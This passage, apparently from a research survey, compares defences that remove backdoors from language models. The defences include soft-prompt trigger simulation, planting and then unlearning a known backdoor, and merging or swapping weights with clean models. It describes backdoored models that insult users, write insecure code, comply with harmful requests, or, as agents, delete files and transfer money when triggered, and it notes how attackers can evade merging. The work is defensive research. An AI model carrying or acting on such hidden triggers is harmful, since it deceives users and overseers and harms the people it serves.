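SANDE finds one substitute and overwrites it once. If a different input can still activate the backdoor, SANDE has no step for finding it. *PromptFix*, by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between searching for a trigger and counteracting it. The method is for text classifiers, and it leaves the classifier's weights frozen. It uses two soft prompts, a simulated trigger $s$ and a fixing prompt $q$, and in outline solves

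$$\min_q \Big[ w\,\ell(q \oplus x,\, y) - \min_s \ell(q \oplus s \oplus x,\, y') \Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the average classification loss, $y$ the correct label, $y'$ the attacker's label and $w$ a weight. The inner search finds the simulated trigger that best produces the attacker's label despite the fixing prompt. The outer step changes the fixing prompt to counteract that trigger while keeping ordinary classifications correct. In practice, Zhang and colleagues train the fixing prompt towards the correct label on triggered inputs, much as OSFT trains a whole model. In each of 25 rounds, they take 100 steps on the trigger and 100 on the fixing prompt. They also penalize changes to the classifier's internal representation of ordinary text.

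The defender has to guess the attacker's label but can try each label in turn. Zhang and colleagues pick the label whose simulated triggers are strongest and most consistent during training. The repair adds a prompt to every input and doesn't remove anything from the model, so the backdoor still works if someone runs the classifier without that prompt.

Because PromptFix trains so few parameters, it can work with very few examples. Zhang and colleagues tested it on classifiers that were trained and poisoned on Amazon product reviews and had an average ASR of 91% in the main experiment. PromptFix reduced ASR to 10.56% with four labelled Amazon reviews, 10.89% with four IMDB film reviews, and 4.86% with eight film reviews. Using film reviews instead of Amazon reviews therefore made little difference to backdoor removal, but accuracy was only 74% with four film reviews and 78% with eight, compared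 with 88% for the original classifiers on Amazon reviews.

This was a fairly easy change of domain, because both collections consist of opinions with the same two labels. PromptFix did much worse against some other attacks, even without a change of domain. When the trigger was a sentence structure, it reduced ASR only from 90.79% to 55.92%.

### Responses without a fixed form

PromptFix works because a classifier's response must be one of a few labels. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet extended it to text generation, where a backdoor often has no clearly defined target. SANDE handles generation by assuming the response is a known phrase at the start of the answer. That assumption suits the insult but does not suit many backdoors an attacker might want.

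Suppose the trigger makes a model write negatively about a particular politician. Li and colleagues argue that the triggered response should be easy to notice, since it has to serve the attacker's purpose. The slant may be easy to notice, but SANDE's first stage needs particular tokens, and every slanted answer may be worded differently. A defender could instead train the soft prompt on a collection of slanted answers, which Li and colleagues didn't try. The soft prompt might then learn something like a general instruction to be critical. Overwriting it could make the model worse at writing criticism when a user asks for it, and leave the backdoor in place.

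Insecure code is even harder to target, because the flaw can be anywhere in the program, may differ each time, and people may not notice it until someone exploits it. The secret key in the tests by Kim and colleagues was easier to target because it was always the same line.

For backdoors like these, knowing the trigger is more useful than knowing the response. OSFT needs no description of the bad behaviour, so in principle the defender can insert the trigger into questions about the politician and supply fair answers. The answers must be free of the flaw the attacker introduced. For insecure code, the repair data must contain secure programs, and a public code collection with the same kinds of flaw could reinforce the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested OSFT only on fixed phrases, and the closest Kim and colleagues came to an open-ended response was the secret key.

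A defender who has seen the response may also know more about the trigger than SANDE assumes. If the company saved the conversations in which the model insulted customers, it has prompts that contain the trigger. The defender can overwrite the response by pairing each whole saved prompt with a good answer and training on that, even if the trigger is too well hidden for anyone to pick out, as Li and colleagues point out it may be. A few dozen varied prompts might be enough, but with only one or two the model could memorise the new answers. This would also work for slanted or insecure answers, provided that someone had recognised them as bad. It seems worth trying before SANDE, though neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested it.

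Li and colleagues repaired only models with a single trigger, and they leave simulating several triggers at once with soft prompts to future work. A model with two backdoors might insult customers in response to one phrase and write insecure code in response to another. A company that had seen only the insults could remove the first backdoor and confirm that the insults had stopped, but it would not know the trigger or response it needs to start removing the second.

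## Planting a known backdoor in order to remove an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger or response can plant a second backdoor. They fine-tune the suspect model until a trigger they have chosen produces a bad response, then remove that behavior by further training or by deleting the weights that produce it. If the hidden backdoor uses the same parts of the model, it should weaken too.

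In the running example, the defender does not know that the trigger is "Current year 2023". They train the suspect model to insult users whenever a prompt contains "BadMagic", and then train it to answer those prompts normally. The second step is OSFT, which usually removes a backdoor when its trigger is known. The defender hopes that the model will also stop reacting to "Current year 2023".

This can fail if different backdoors don't change a model in similar ways. Even if they do, the model could learn a narrow exception for "BadMagic" and keep whatever the two backdoors share. The defender also has to plant a backdoor that resembles one they have never seen.

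### What backdoors have in common

Iwahana and colleagues compared backdoors by how their triggers change a model's activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ on the last token of a prompt $x$. The trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference that a trigger $\tau$ makes over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(\tau(x)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

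Subtracting the activations for the untriggered prompt removes most of what depends on the prompt's subject. The cosine similarity of two TACs is 1 if the triggers push the activations in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Each model in this comparison had two jailbreak backdoors, which made it comply with harmful requests. When both triggers were the same kind, such as two inserted strings, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. When one trigger was an inserted string and the other was a writing style or grammatical pattern, it was 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity was less consistent in the early layers, as one would expect if those layers mostly process the wording of the prompt.

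The similarity may arise only because both triggers make the model do the same thing. Later layers are close to the output, so they might look alike for any two inputs that lead to compliance. Iwahana and colleagues checked this on four prompts for which the two triggers produced quite different answers, and the similarity stayed high. But in the example they print, the model complied both times, describing a spam script in one answer and writing it in the other.

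A better check used an optimisation method to find text that makes a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where the two backdoors and this text produced similar answers, the backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the text. This suggests that the backdoors have more in common than the answers they produce, although 16 prompts is a small sample.

They also planted both backdoors in the same training run, which may encourage a model to learn one mechanism for both. A defender would instead plant the second backdoor later, in a model that someone else has poisoned. They found that a Llama model whose hidden trigger was a long random string complied with 33% of harmful prompts containing "BadMagic" before anyone had planted that trigger, compared with 5% of the prompts without it. Its backdoor had apparently spread to other odd strings, so a backdoor planted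 with such a string would reinforce behavior the model already had. Llama models with a style or grammatical trigger complied with at most 9% of the prompts containing "BadMagic".

Li and Kim looked for the part of the network that holds a backdoor. Language models alternate between attention modules, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, undoing the poisoned changes to the MLPs eliminated the backdoor, but undoing those to the attention modules did not. The changes were also highly redundant. The backdoor kept working until Li and Kim undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, and also when they shuffled the changes between blocks.

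These tests show where one backdoor is stored and that a repair confined to a few layers would probably fail. They don't show that two backdoors share the same weights.

### Planting a backdoor and training it away

In an early version of the method, Lin, Yu and colleagues (*Backdoor Collapse*, 2025) planted two triggers in models with a hidden backdoor. In their example, the hidden trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answers with "Aha". The planted triggers were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both produced the harmless response "What can I say". An extra term in the loss pulled the final-layer activations for the two planted triggers together. Lin and colleagues then trained the model to answer prompts containing the planted triggers correctly.

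On a sentiment classification task, with three hidden triggers tested in each of three models, the method reduced the average attack success rate from between 94% and 99%, depending on the model, to between 3% and 6%. Plain supervised fine-tuning left it at 41% for Mistral and about 90% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lin and colleagues found that prompts with the hidden trigger and prompts with the planted triggers clustered together in the final layer. They explain this by overwriting, in which the planted response is trained so strongly that the hidden trigger begins to produce it too. If so, the clustering is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because prompts that lead to the same response will have similar activations just before the output. The overwriting is more informative, because it means that training on the planted triggers changed the response to the hidden one, which the defender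 had never used.

Iwahana and colleagues dropped the clustering term and planted a single backdoor with the same aim as the hidden one. For a model recipient facing a possible jailbreak backdoor, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful prompts that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include harmful prompts without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its safety training.
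2. Fine-tune the result on 200 harmful prompts that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals.

The table shows the ASR of the hidden trigger before and after both steps, in per cent.

| Hidden trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 → 1.0 | 84.8 → 1.0 | 77.8 → 0.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 → 7.1 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 |
| Grammatical pattern | 77.8 → 2.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

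There were 99 test prompts, so 1.0% is one prompt. The worst result, for Shakespearean style on Llama, is seven prompts. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all nine cases. Nearly all of the drop came in the second step. After the first step, the hidden triggers worked about as well as before or slightly better.

Part of the improvement might come from training on refusals alone. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful prompts and refusals without any trigger. This left ASR at 57.6% for the random string, 87.9% for the style and 24.2% for the grammatical pattern, so the planted trigger adds a great deal.

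It is less clear that planting the known backdoor helps. The main comparisons don't include a run that skips this step and only trains the suspect model to refuse harmful prompts containing "BadMagic". This training alone might teach the model to refuse harmful requests even when they contain odd text, which could be enough to disable a trigger that is a random string. If so, the defender wouldn't need to plant a backdoor or find 200 harmful answers to plant it with.

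Some of what counts as a Shakespearean backdoor could be an ordinary weakness in the model's refusals. In another test, Iwahana and colleagues used Bible-style rewording as the planted trigger. Llama models complied with more than 80% of the reworded prompts before any training on that style, including the model whose hidden trigger was a random string. Archaic wording may disguise a harmful request or produce answers that the refusal keywords miss.

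The method also worked on the insult from the running example. On Mistral, three hidden triggers made the model begin with "You are stupid" at least 96% of the time, and the repair reduced this to 3% or less. But the planted backdoor used the same phrase, and a defender who knows the phrase could use SANDE instead.

### Cutting out the shared weights

Li and Kim plant backdoors only in copies of the suspect model. They use the copies to work out which weights a backdoor tends to occupy, then reset those weights in the suspect model.

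For each of six variants, they take two copies. They fine-tune one on 500 clean examples from Alpaca, and the other on the same 500 examples plus 500 poisoned versions with a new trigger and response. Then they subtract the weights:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}.$$

Both copies start from the same suspect weights, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels what the suspect model already contained, including the hidden backdoor. The difference mainly reflects the poisoned examples, but it may also include some effect of longer training, because the poisoned copy is trained on twice as many examples.

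They next score each MLP channel, a hidden unit together with its weights. If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change to channel $j$ in variant $i$, and there are $N$ variants, the score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<m}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{m,j})\}.$$

The first term is the average size of the change. The second is the average agreement between pairs of variants, where changes in opposing directions count as zero. Li and Kim set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

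With access to all the weights, the method resets the highest-scoring 3% of channels in each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, or 8% for the 13B model, to random starting values. In the adapter-only case, it zeroes 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP changes. Mistral also required suppressing a few attention heads. Finally, the model is fine-tuned on about 200 clean samples to repair the damage.

The table gives the average ASR (%) over five attacks. The last column is a baseline for the adapter case. For this baseline, Li and Kim removed randomly sampled neurons and then fine-tuned in the same way.

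| Model and triggered response | Before | Repaired, all weights | Repaired, adapter only | Random removal, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, insults | 28.16 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 6.12 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, insults | 52.37 | 3.20 | 3.49 | 17.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, insults | 57.85 | 3.58 | 5.56 | 29.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals | 82.01 | 6.67 | 10.76 | 65.40 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusals | 87.75 | 26.46 | 12.94 | 82.80 |

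(Li and Kim print 84.75% as the starting average for refusals on the 13B model, but their five results average 87.75%.)

The random baseline shows how much the choice of channels matters. For insults on the 7B model, removing random parts of the adapter and fine-tuning achieved most of the reduction in ASR. For refusals, this lowered ASR only a little, while removing the high-scoring channels cut it by more than 70 percentage points. The high-scoring channels evidently matter to a backdoor that was not used to compute the scores.

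It is harder to say whether the method finds them because they are *shared*. For one refusal backdoor on the 7B model, Li and Kim tested each half of the score separately. Size alone brought ASR to 10.26%, agreement alone to 77.04%, and the full score to 10.66%. The agreement term was meant to separate the shared mechanism from features specific to particular triggers, but adding it didn't improve removal and only raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by about half a point.

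Using more pairs lowered the ASR for the same backdoor from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six. Insult backdoors needed fewer pairs, and using more than five added little in any of the three cases tested. Averaging over several variants probably makes the size estimates less dependent on any one trigger, even without the agreement term.

The adapter results have a simpler partial explanation. Zeroing part of an adapter returns that part of the model to the frozen base, which was clean in these attacks. Li and Kim's method doesn't require the defender to compare anything with a clean model, but a defender who repairs only the adapter still benefits from the clean base. This might be why the adapter repair did better than the full-weight repair on the hardest case, refusals in the 13B model.

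### Which removals carry over

A more direct way to test whether removing one backdoor also removes others is to put several in one model, remove one and test the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* did this with eight backdoors in six models. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle".

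Since the clean-training control had no effect, any change in the other backdoors came from the 1% of passages that contained the targeted trigger.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also removed the French one. The effect was mostly mutual, since removing the French backdoor weakened the other three. But removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly intact. Across all the models, the fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, they still appeared almost every time after backdoors from other classes were removed. Removing one fixed-sentence backdoor affected the other, but not equally in both directions.

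*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, which would explain why removing them affected other backdoors but not the reverse. Alternatively, the model may have learned them more thoroughly. Every poisoned "BOB" example has the same continuation, so training can push its probability very close to 1, whereas a passage in French can continue in many ways. As with ordinary clean training, a backdoor learned that well has almost no gradient at the start of a repair. One could test this by planting the fixed sentences with fewer poisoned examples, until they were no stronger than the other backdoors.

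The insult in the running example is also a fixed phrase. Iwahana and colleagues removed it by planting the same phrase, and Li and Kim removed it by planting other insults. Neither result shows that removing a planted French backdoor, for example, would stop a model from insulting people.

To explain the pattern, the study compares how removals change the model. For a removal run $b'$, let $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ be the average amount by which component $\ell$'s activations change on prompts containing the trigger for backdoor $b$. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) adds up the differences between that run and the run that targeted $b$ itself:

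$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\big|.$$

Smaller distances were associated with a lower remaining attack success rate (ASR). The rank correlation averaged 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

This explains less than it seems to. A model that no longer writes French after the French trigger will process that trigger differently, whichever run caused the change, so its activations should resemble those of a model repaired directly. CASD also measures only the size of each component's change, not its direction. A defender couldn't use it to choose which backdoor to plant, because calculating it requires the hidden trigger.

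The Gaperon models are the most realistic test. Their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor from the 8B model also reduced the success rate of the French and German ones. This suggests that removal can do what a model's recipient needs, which is to weaken a backdoor that someone else planted earlier in training.

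The similarity of the triggers is a bigger problem. A model trained to ignore "Toska Meraki Tartle" may learn to ignore any three strange words in the middle of a passage. The study acknowledges this and includes one small test, in which ten owl emojis replaced the trigger for positive text. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive one, while removing the positive one had a noticeable effect on the French one. But transfer between these two was weak to begin with, so a pair with strong transfer, such as French and lower case, would have been more informative.

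### Knowing the attacker's aim

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not the trigger. When they planted an insult backdoor to remove a hidden jailbreak, the jailbreak's attack success rate barely fell.

Li and Kim's results point to the same requirement, although they present their method as needing no prior knowledge. In their example, the hidden response is "You are stupid!" and the planted ones include "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". Resetting the channels found with one insult attack reduced ASR to 5% or less in models with other insult attacks. On a refusal backdoor, resetting those channels left ASR at 84.26%, compared with 7.54% for channels found with planted refusals. They conclude that the defender should plant backdoors in the same domain of behaviour as the hidden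 one, which requires some idea of what the hidden backdoor does.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got more encouraging results without matching the planted backdoor's behaviour to that of the hidden one. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Hidden backdoors made it delete files, change a password or transfer money in response to triggers such as a place name, a network address or the language of the prompt. The defender planted a backdoor with an independently chosen trigger and response, then trained the model to ignore that trigger.

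Planting a known backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the hidden backdoors in 115 experiments. Of the rest, 15 kept working as before, 10 worked some of the time, and 19 now produced the defender's planted response, much like the overwriting that Lin and colleagues describe. (These counts add up to 38% of 115, not the expected 44%, so the figures are slightly inconsistent.) The hidden backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that went on to remove the planted backdoor. Training the model to carry out the user's task did so in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for training it to announce the trigger and decline.

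The kind of trigger mattered more here than the kind of response. When both triggers were place names, for example, the hidden backdoor always either disappeared or took on the planted response. There was no comparable pattern when the results were grouped by the area of the hidden and planted actions, such as banking or office work.

The training set-up may explain much of this. Huang and colleagues taught the model to write a recognition phrase before each harmful action, and triggers of the same kind shared a phrase. Planting a second place-name backdoor therefore taught the model to follow the existing phrase with a new action, but an attacker has no reason to include such a phrase.

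It is also unclear when two backdoors have the same aim. Deleting a file and transferring money have different consequences, but in both cases the agent abandons the user's task and makes a harmful tool call. An insult and a jailbreak may have less in common, since one adds a phrase to an ordinary answer and the other switches off refusals. If so, the results of Huang and colleagues would be compatible with those of Iwahana and colleagues, and a defender would need only a rough idea of the aim, though nobody has worked out how rough it can be.

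Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant several backdoors with different aims and remove them together, although they expect this to require more computation and perhaps reduce the model's utility. An attacker who anticipates the method could design a backdoor whose activation changes are unlike those of the usual backdoors. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this.

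Attackers can also plant several backdoors in one model. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them. Removing the defensive backdoor as well brought the success rates of 19 of 21 below 5%. Iwahana and colleagues planted their defensive backdoor alongside three hidden jailbreaks during training, and removing it left all three with success rates of about 4% or less. Those three had the same aim, though, unlike the backdoors in the model that insults users after one phrase and writes insecure code after a different one.

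### Where the examples came from

None of these methods needs examples of the hidden trigger. The experiments don't establish whether the methods also work without in-domain data, because in nearly all of them the attacker and the defender used data from similar sources.

| Study | Attacker's examples | Defender's examples | Same source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Public datasets for sentiment, news topics and safety | Clean subset of the training data | Yes |
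| Li and Kim | Not named | Alpaca for the variants | Probably |
| Iwahana and colleagues, jailbreaks | Alpaca plus 200 harmful prompts | Other harmful prompts | Apparently, for the harmful prompts |
| *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, most backdoors | FineWeb-Edu | Other samples from FineWeb-Edu | Yes |
| *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, French and German | Gaperon's pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu | Unclear |
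| Huang and colleagues | Tasks based on the AgentDyn benchmark | Tasks based on the same benchmark | Partly |

Li and Kim took their attacks from earlier work, and the prompts they print are general instructions like those in Alpaca. Iwahana and colleagues used different harmful prompts for the attacker and the defender, but both sets appear to come from the one public benchmark on which they built their experiments.

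The French and German backdoors come closest to a real mismatch between the poisoned text and the repair text. Even in the Llama and Qwen models, their poisoned passages came from Gaperon's pretraining data, with new triggers, while the repair text came from FineWeb-Edu. The repair still worked, but the rest of the text used to plant the backdoors also came from FineWeb-Edu, and Gaperon's own data may overlap with it.

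The agent experiments also hint, less strongly, that the defender's data can come from another domain. In one example, the hidden backdoor made the agent transfer money in a banking task, and the planted one made it copy out a file in a set of everyday tasks. If the training examples came from the corresponding parts of the benchmark, the defender succeeded with tasks from another area. But both areas used the same format and the same kinds of tool call, which could matter more than the subject.

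Li and Kim average over six variants, each with different clean examples, so that the effects of particular prompts cancel out. But every example comes from Alpaca, so averaging doesn't remove effects common to Alpaca prompts. A channel that responds strongly to poisoning only on short general instructions would get a high score in all six variants, while one that carries the backdoor in long support conversations might not.

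A hidden backdoor that fires only in one domain would be an even harder test. The secret-key backdoor that Kim and colleagues planted, which fired only on coding requests, mostly survived OSFT on Alpaca prompts, even though OSFT used the actual trigger. Removing a substitute trigger on the same prompts seems unlikely to work better. However, Li and Kim did remove a backdoor that inserted a line into Python programs, cutting ASR from 67.36% to 2.01% on CodeLlama-7B. If their variants used ordinary Alpaca prompts in that test too, the result would be good evidence against this worry, but they don't describe its data separately.

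A change of domain would be straightforward to test with the existing models. A researcher could take the Qwen1.5 model in which Li and colleagues planted the insult through Alpaca, plant and remove a second insult using only OpenOrca, then measure how often the first still appears on Alpaca prompts. Qwen1.5 suits this test better than Llama2 because its backdoor survived plain SFT on OpenOrca.

Lack of in-domain data also makes it harder to guess the attacker's aim. The invented company's defender has the public instruction set but has never seen the support logs, so they might plant backdoors that trigger insults, refusals and jailbreaks. A backdoor in the support data could instead make the model approve refunds or give out another customer's address, and the defender would need some knowledge of the company's support work to think of planting those behaviors.

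## Models used in place of data

A defender without clean in-domain data may still be able to get models trained on such data. Another model's weights can provide some of what a model would have learned from the missing examples, and the suspect model itself can generate responses to prompts for which the defender has no correct ones. Most of these methods still use some data, though, and they add assumptions about which models are clean.

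### Mixing in the base model's weights

The repair that Zhang and colleagues tested on review classifiers is called Fine-mixing. For each weight, the defender picks at random whether to keep its value in the suspect weights $\theta$ or restore its value in the clean base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Here $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Restoring more weights weakens the backdoor further but loses more of what the model learned about its task. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a small clean set, which recovers much of the accuracy.

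Fine-tuning without the mixing step left the attack success rate (ASR) at about 100% for every attack on three collections of reviews, and Fine-Pruning never got it below 98%. Fine-mixing produced average ASRs of 12% to 18%, but in one attack a trigger word still worked on 66% of IMDB reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the suspect weights that fine-tuning had changed most, instead of a random selection. That left average ASRs of 23% to 25%, presumably because some of the largest changes encoded the backdoor.

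Fine-mixing normally includes a separate step for trigger words. If a rare word's embedding (its input vector) changed a great deal in fine-tuning, the word may be a trigger. For word $i$, with embedding change $\delta_i$ and frequency $f_i$ in ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

and restore the base embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words. In one backdoored model the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. This step needs word counts but no clean examples. It would probably miss "Current year 2023", because those words are common, and it can't find anything in a LoRA adapter that leaves the embeddings alone.

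### The perfect score in the 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues included Fine-mixing in their comparison of in-domain and out-of-domain repair data. It reduced ASR to 0.0% in all eight tests, including those on the Qwen1.5 models whose backdoors survived plain SFT on either dataset. It also did so when the trigger produced one of several insults at random. These results suggest that the source of the repair data may not matter when a clean model's weights are available.

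But Li and colleagues describe the clean model in these tests as a version trained on the clean 95% of the fine-tuning mixture, without the 5% of examples that were poisoned, rather than as the public base model. So even the "out-of-domain" repairs drew on a great deal of in-domain data, through the clean model's weights.

Li and colleagues also chose the weights differently. They kept the suspect weights that were closest to the clean model's and replaced the rest. If they kept a share $\rho$ of the weights, the mixed model must satisfy

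$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2^2 \le \rho\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2^2,$$

because the smallest differences can't add up to more than their proportional share of the total. In practice the mixed model is probably much closer to the clean one than this limit requires. It would be surprising if the backdoor had survived.

A defender who had this clean model could use it instead of the suspect model. Li and colleagues object that Fine-mixing depends on a clean model that may not be available, and their objection is stronger than they suggest. A more useful test would mix the suspect Llama2 model with the public Llama2-7b weights and then fine-tune only on the other dataset. We can't infer the result of that test from the 0.0% figures.

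### Training a small clean model

In *Lethe*, the defender makes the clean model. The customer described earlier, who sent data to a dishonest training company, fine-tunes the base model on about 10% of that data. Chen and colleagues merge the resulting weights $\hat\theta$ with the suspect weights $\theta$ by spherical interpolation:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta,$$

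where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ sets the share of the clean model. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually differ by a small angle, in which case this is close to an ordinary weighted average. Relative to the base model, the merged weights have changed by about

$$(1-t)(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}) + t(\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Both models learned the customer's task, so their useful changes should partly reinforce each other. Only the suspect model contains the backdoor, so the merge multiplies the changes that cause it by $1-t$. Whether that is enough to remove the backdoor depends on how strong it was and how the rest of the network responds.

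Chen and colleagues add a second defence that works on the prompt. An algorithm picks out keywords from each prompt and looks up their definitions in WordNet, a public dictionary database. The model receives the prompt together with these definitions, and the definitions are meant to draw its attention away from the trigger.

The table shows some of their results, in per cent ASR, for models that write text or code. The trigger in the chat attack is a combination of topics spread over several turns of a conversation. The trigger is a topic in one of the other two attacks and a phrase in the other.

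| Backdoor | Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, several turns | Llama 2 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Chat, several turns | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 75.0 | 55.0 | 16.0 |
| Chat, single topic | Llama 2 | 43.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chat, single topic | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Inserted line of code | Llama | 43.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Inserted line of code | Llama 2 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 |

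Lethe did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning in every row, and often much better, but it wasn't always the best method. Against the multi-turn chat attack, Fine-Pruning reached 3.5% on Llama 2, and a defence that checks the output as the model generates it reached 11% on DeepSeek-R1.

Merging alone lowered ASR less than the headline figures suggest. In labelling emotions in tweets, with a trigger whose words were scattered through the prompt, merging cut ASR on Llama 2 from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions cut it to 3.1%. Part of the backdoor was therefore still in the weights, and anyone who ran the merged model without the definitions would be exposed to it.

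An attacker can also prepare for the merge. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who trains a clean model and subtracts its weights from the backdoored ones to partly cancel the effect of merging. After repair, the backdoor succeeded 8.59% of the time according to the paper's text, or 15.3% according to its table, both well above the 3.1% for the original attack.

The comparison also leaves out the small clean model on its own. That model was trained on clean data from a clean base, so it shouldn't have the backdoor, and merging is worthwhile only if the merged model gives better answers. For tweets, 1,600 examples might well be enough to train a decent classifier. Merging is easier to justify for a general assistant, where the suspect model has learned much more than a model could learn from a small sample.

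### Swapping parts with another model

A defender who has no clean base model may be able to find another fine-tuned model with the same architecture. Guided Module Substitution, proposed in *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces parts of the suspect model with parts of this proxy. It searches for which layers to take from the proxy and which of six kinds of weight matrix, four in the attention modules and two in the MLPs.

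BERT's basic version has 12 layers, so there are $2^{72}$ ways of choosing which matrices to replace, far too many to test. The method searches greedily:

1. Replace all six kinds of matrix in every layer with the proxy's.
2. Try giving back one kind of matrix in all the selected layers, or all the selected matrices in one layer.
3. Keep the change that gives the best score, and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when several rounds bring no improvement or only one matrix is left, then return the best model found.

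For BERT this takes fewer than 200 evaluations. The score is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{ASR}} + \alpha\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{acc}}),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success, $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the loss of accuracy and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy matters.

Tong and colleagues estimate the fall in ASR without the trigger by using the suspect training data, or about 1% of it. They use a random sample in place of clean data, assuming that most examples are clean. They use the examples whose labels the model predicts most confidently in place of poisoned data, because backdoored models tend to predict the attacker's response with especially high confidence. Neither sample has to be pure, since the search only has to compare candidates roughly.

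This suits a trainer whose data includes poisoned examples they can't identify, but it is much less useful to a recipient who has no access to that data. If a 1% sample contained no poison, the search would find nothing to remove. A company that had saved conversations in which its model insulted customers might use those instead, and Tong and colleagues mention user reports as a possible source.

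They report better results than the strongest competing defence, particularly against triggers made by substituting synonyms. They tested both BERT-like models and larger language models, but all four datasets involve choosing a label. Free-text answers would need a different measure of accuracy, and confidence may be a poor indicator of poisoning when the triggered response varies from one prompt to the next.

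Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, do not need the poisoned sample. They combine two or more models, none of which has to be clean. They first search for combinations that follow simple rules about architecture, such as not placing modules from the same model next to each other. They then pick the best combination by comparing the candidates' internal representations on 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

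A network with two linear layers shows why this could work. Let the base model compute $W_2W_1x$. Fine-tuning model $A$ changes the two matrices by $\Delta W_1^A$ and $\Delta W_2^A$ and, ignoring the small product of the two changes, adds

$$W_2\,\Delta W_1^A + \Delta W_2^A\,W_1$$

to the matrix that the network applies to $x$. If the defender takes the first layer from $A$ and the second from $B$, the addition becomes

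$$W_2\,\Delta W_1^A + \Delta W_2^B\,W_1.$$

The combined model has half of each model's backdoor, so a backdoor that needs both of its halves doesn't work. A skill that both models learned in a similar way can survive, because each model supplies a compatible half.

Li, Arora and colleagues prove that switching layers moves the outputs at least as far from the two original models, on average, as averaging the weights does. The proof uses the triangle inequality and would hold for any changes made in fine-tuning, useful or harmful, so it doesn't show that switching removes backdoors in particular. Whether it does depends on the two models having learned similar skills and different backdoors, which has to be tested by experiment.

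### Whether there is a clean model to borrow

| Method | Model it borrows from | Data it still uses | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing | Base model | A small clean set with answers | The base model |
| Fine-mixing in the 2024 comparison | Model trained on the clean part of the mixture | 10,000 clean examples | The other model |
| Lethe | Base model | About 10% of the clean fine-tuning data | The base model and the data |
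| Guided Module Substitution | One model for a similar task | The suspect training data, or a small part of it | That the other model adds no backdoor of its own |
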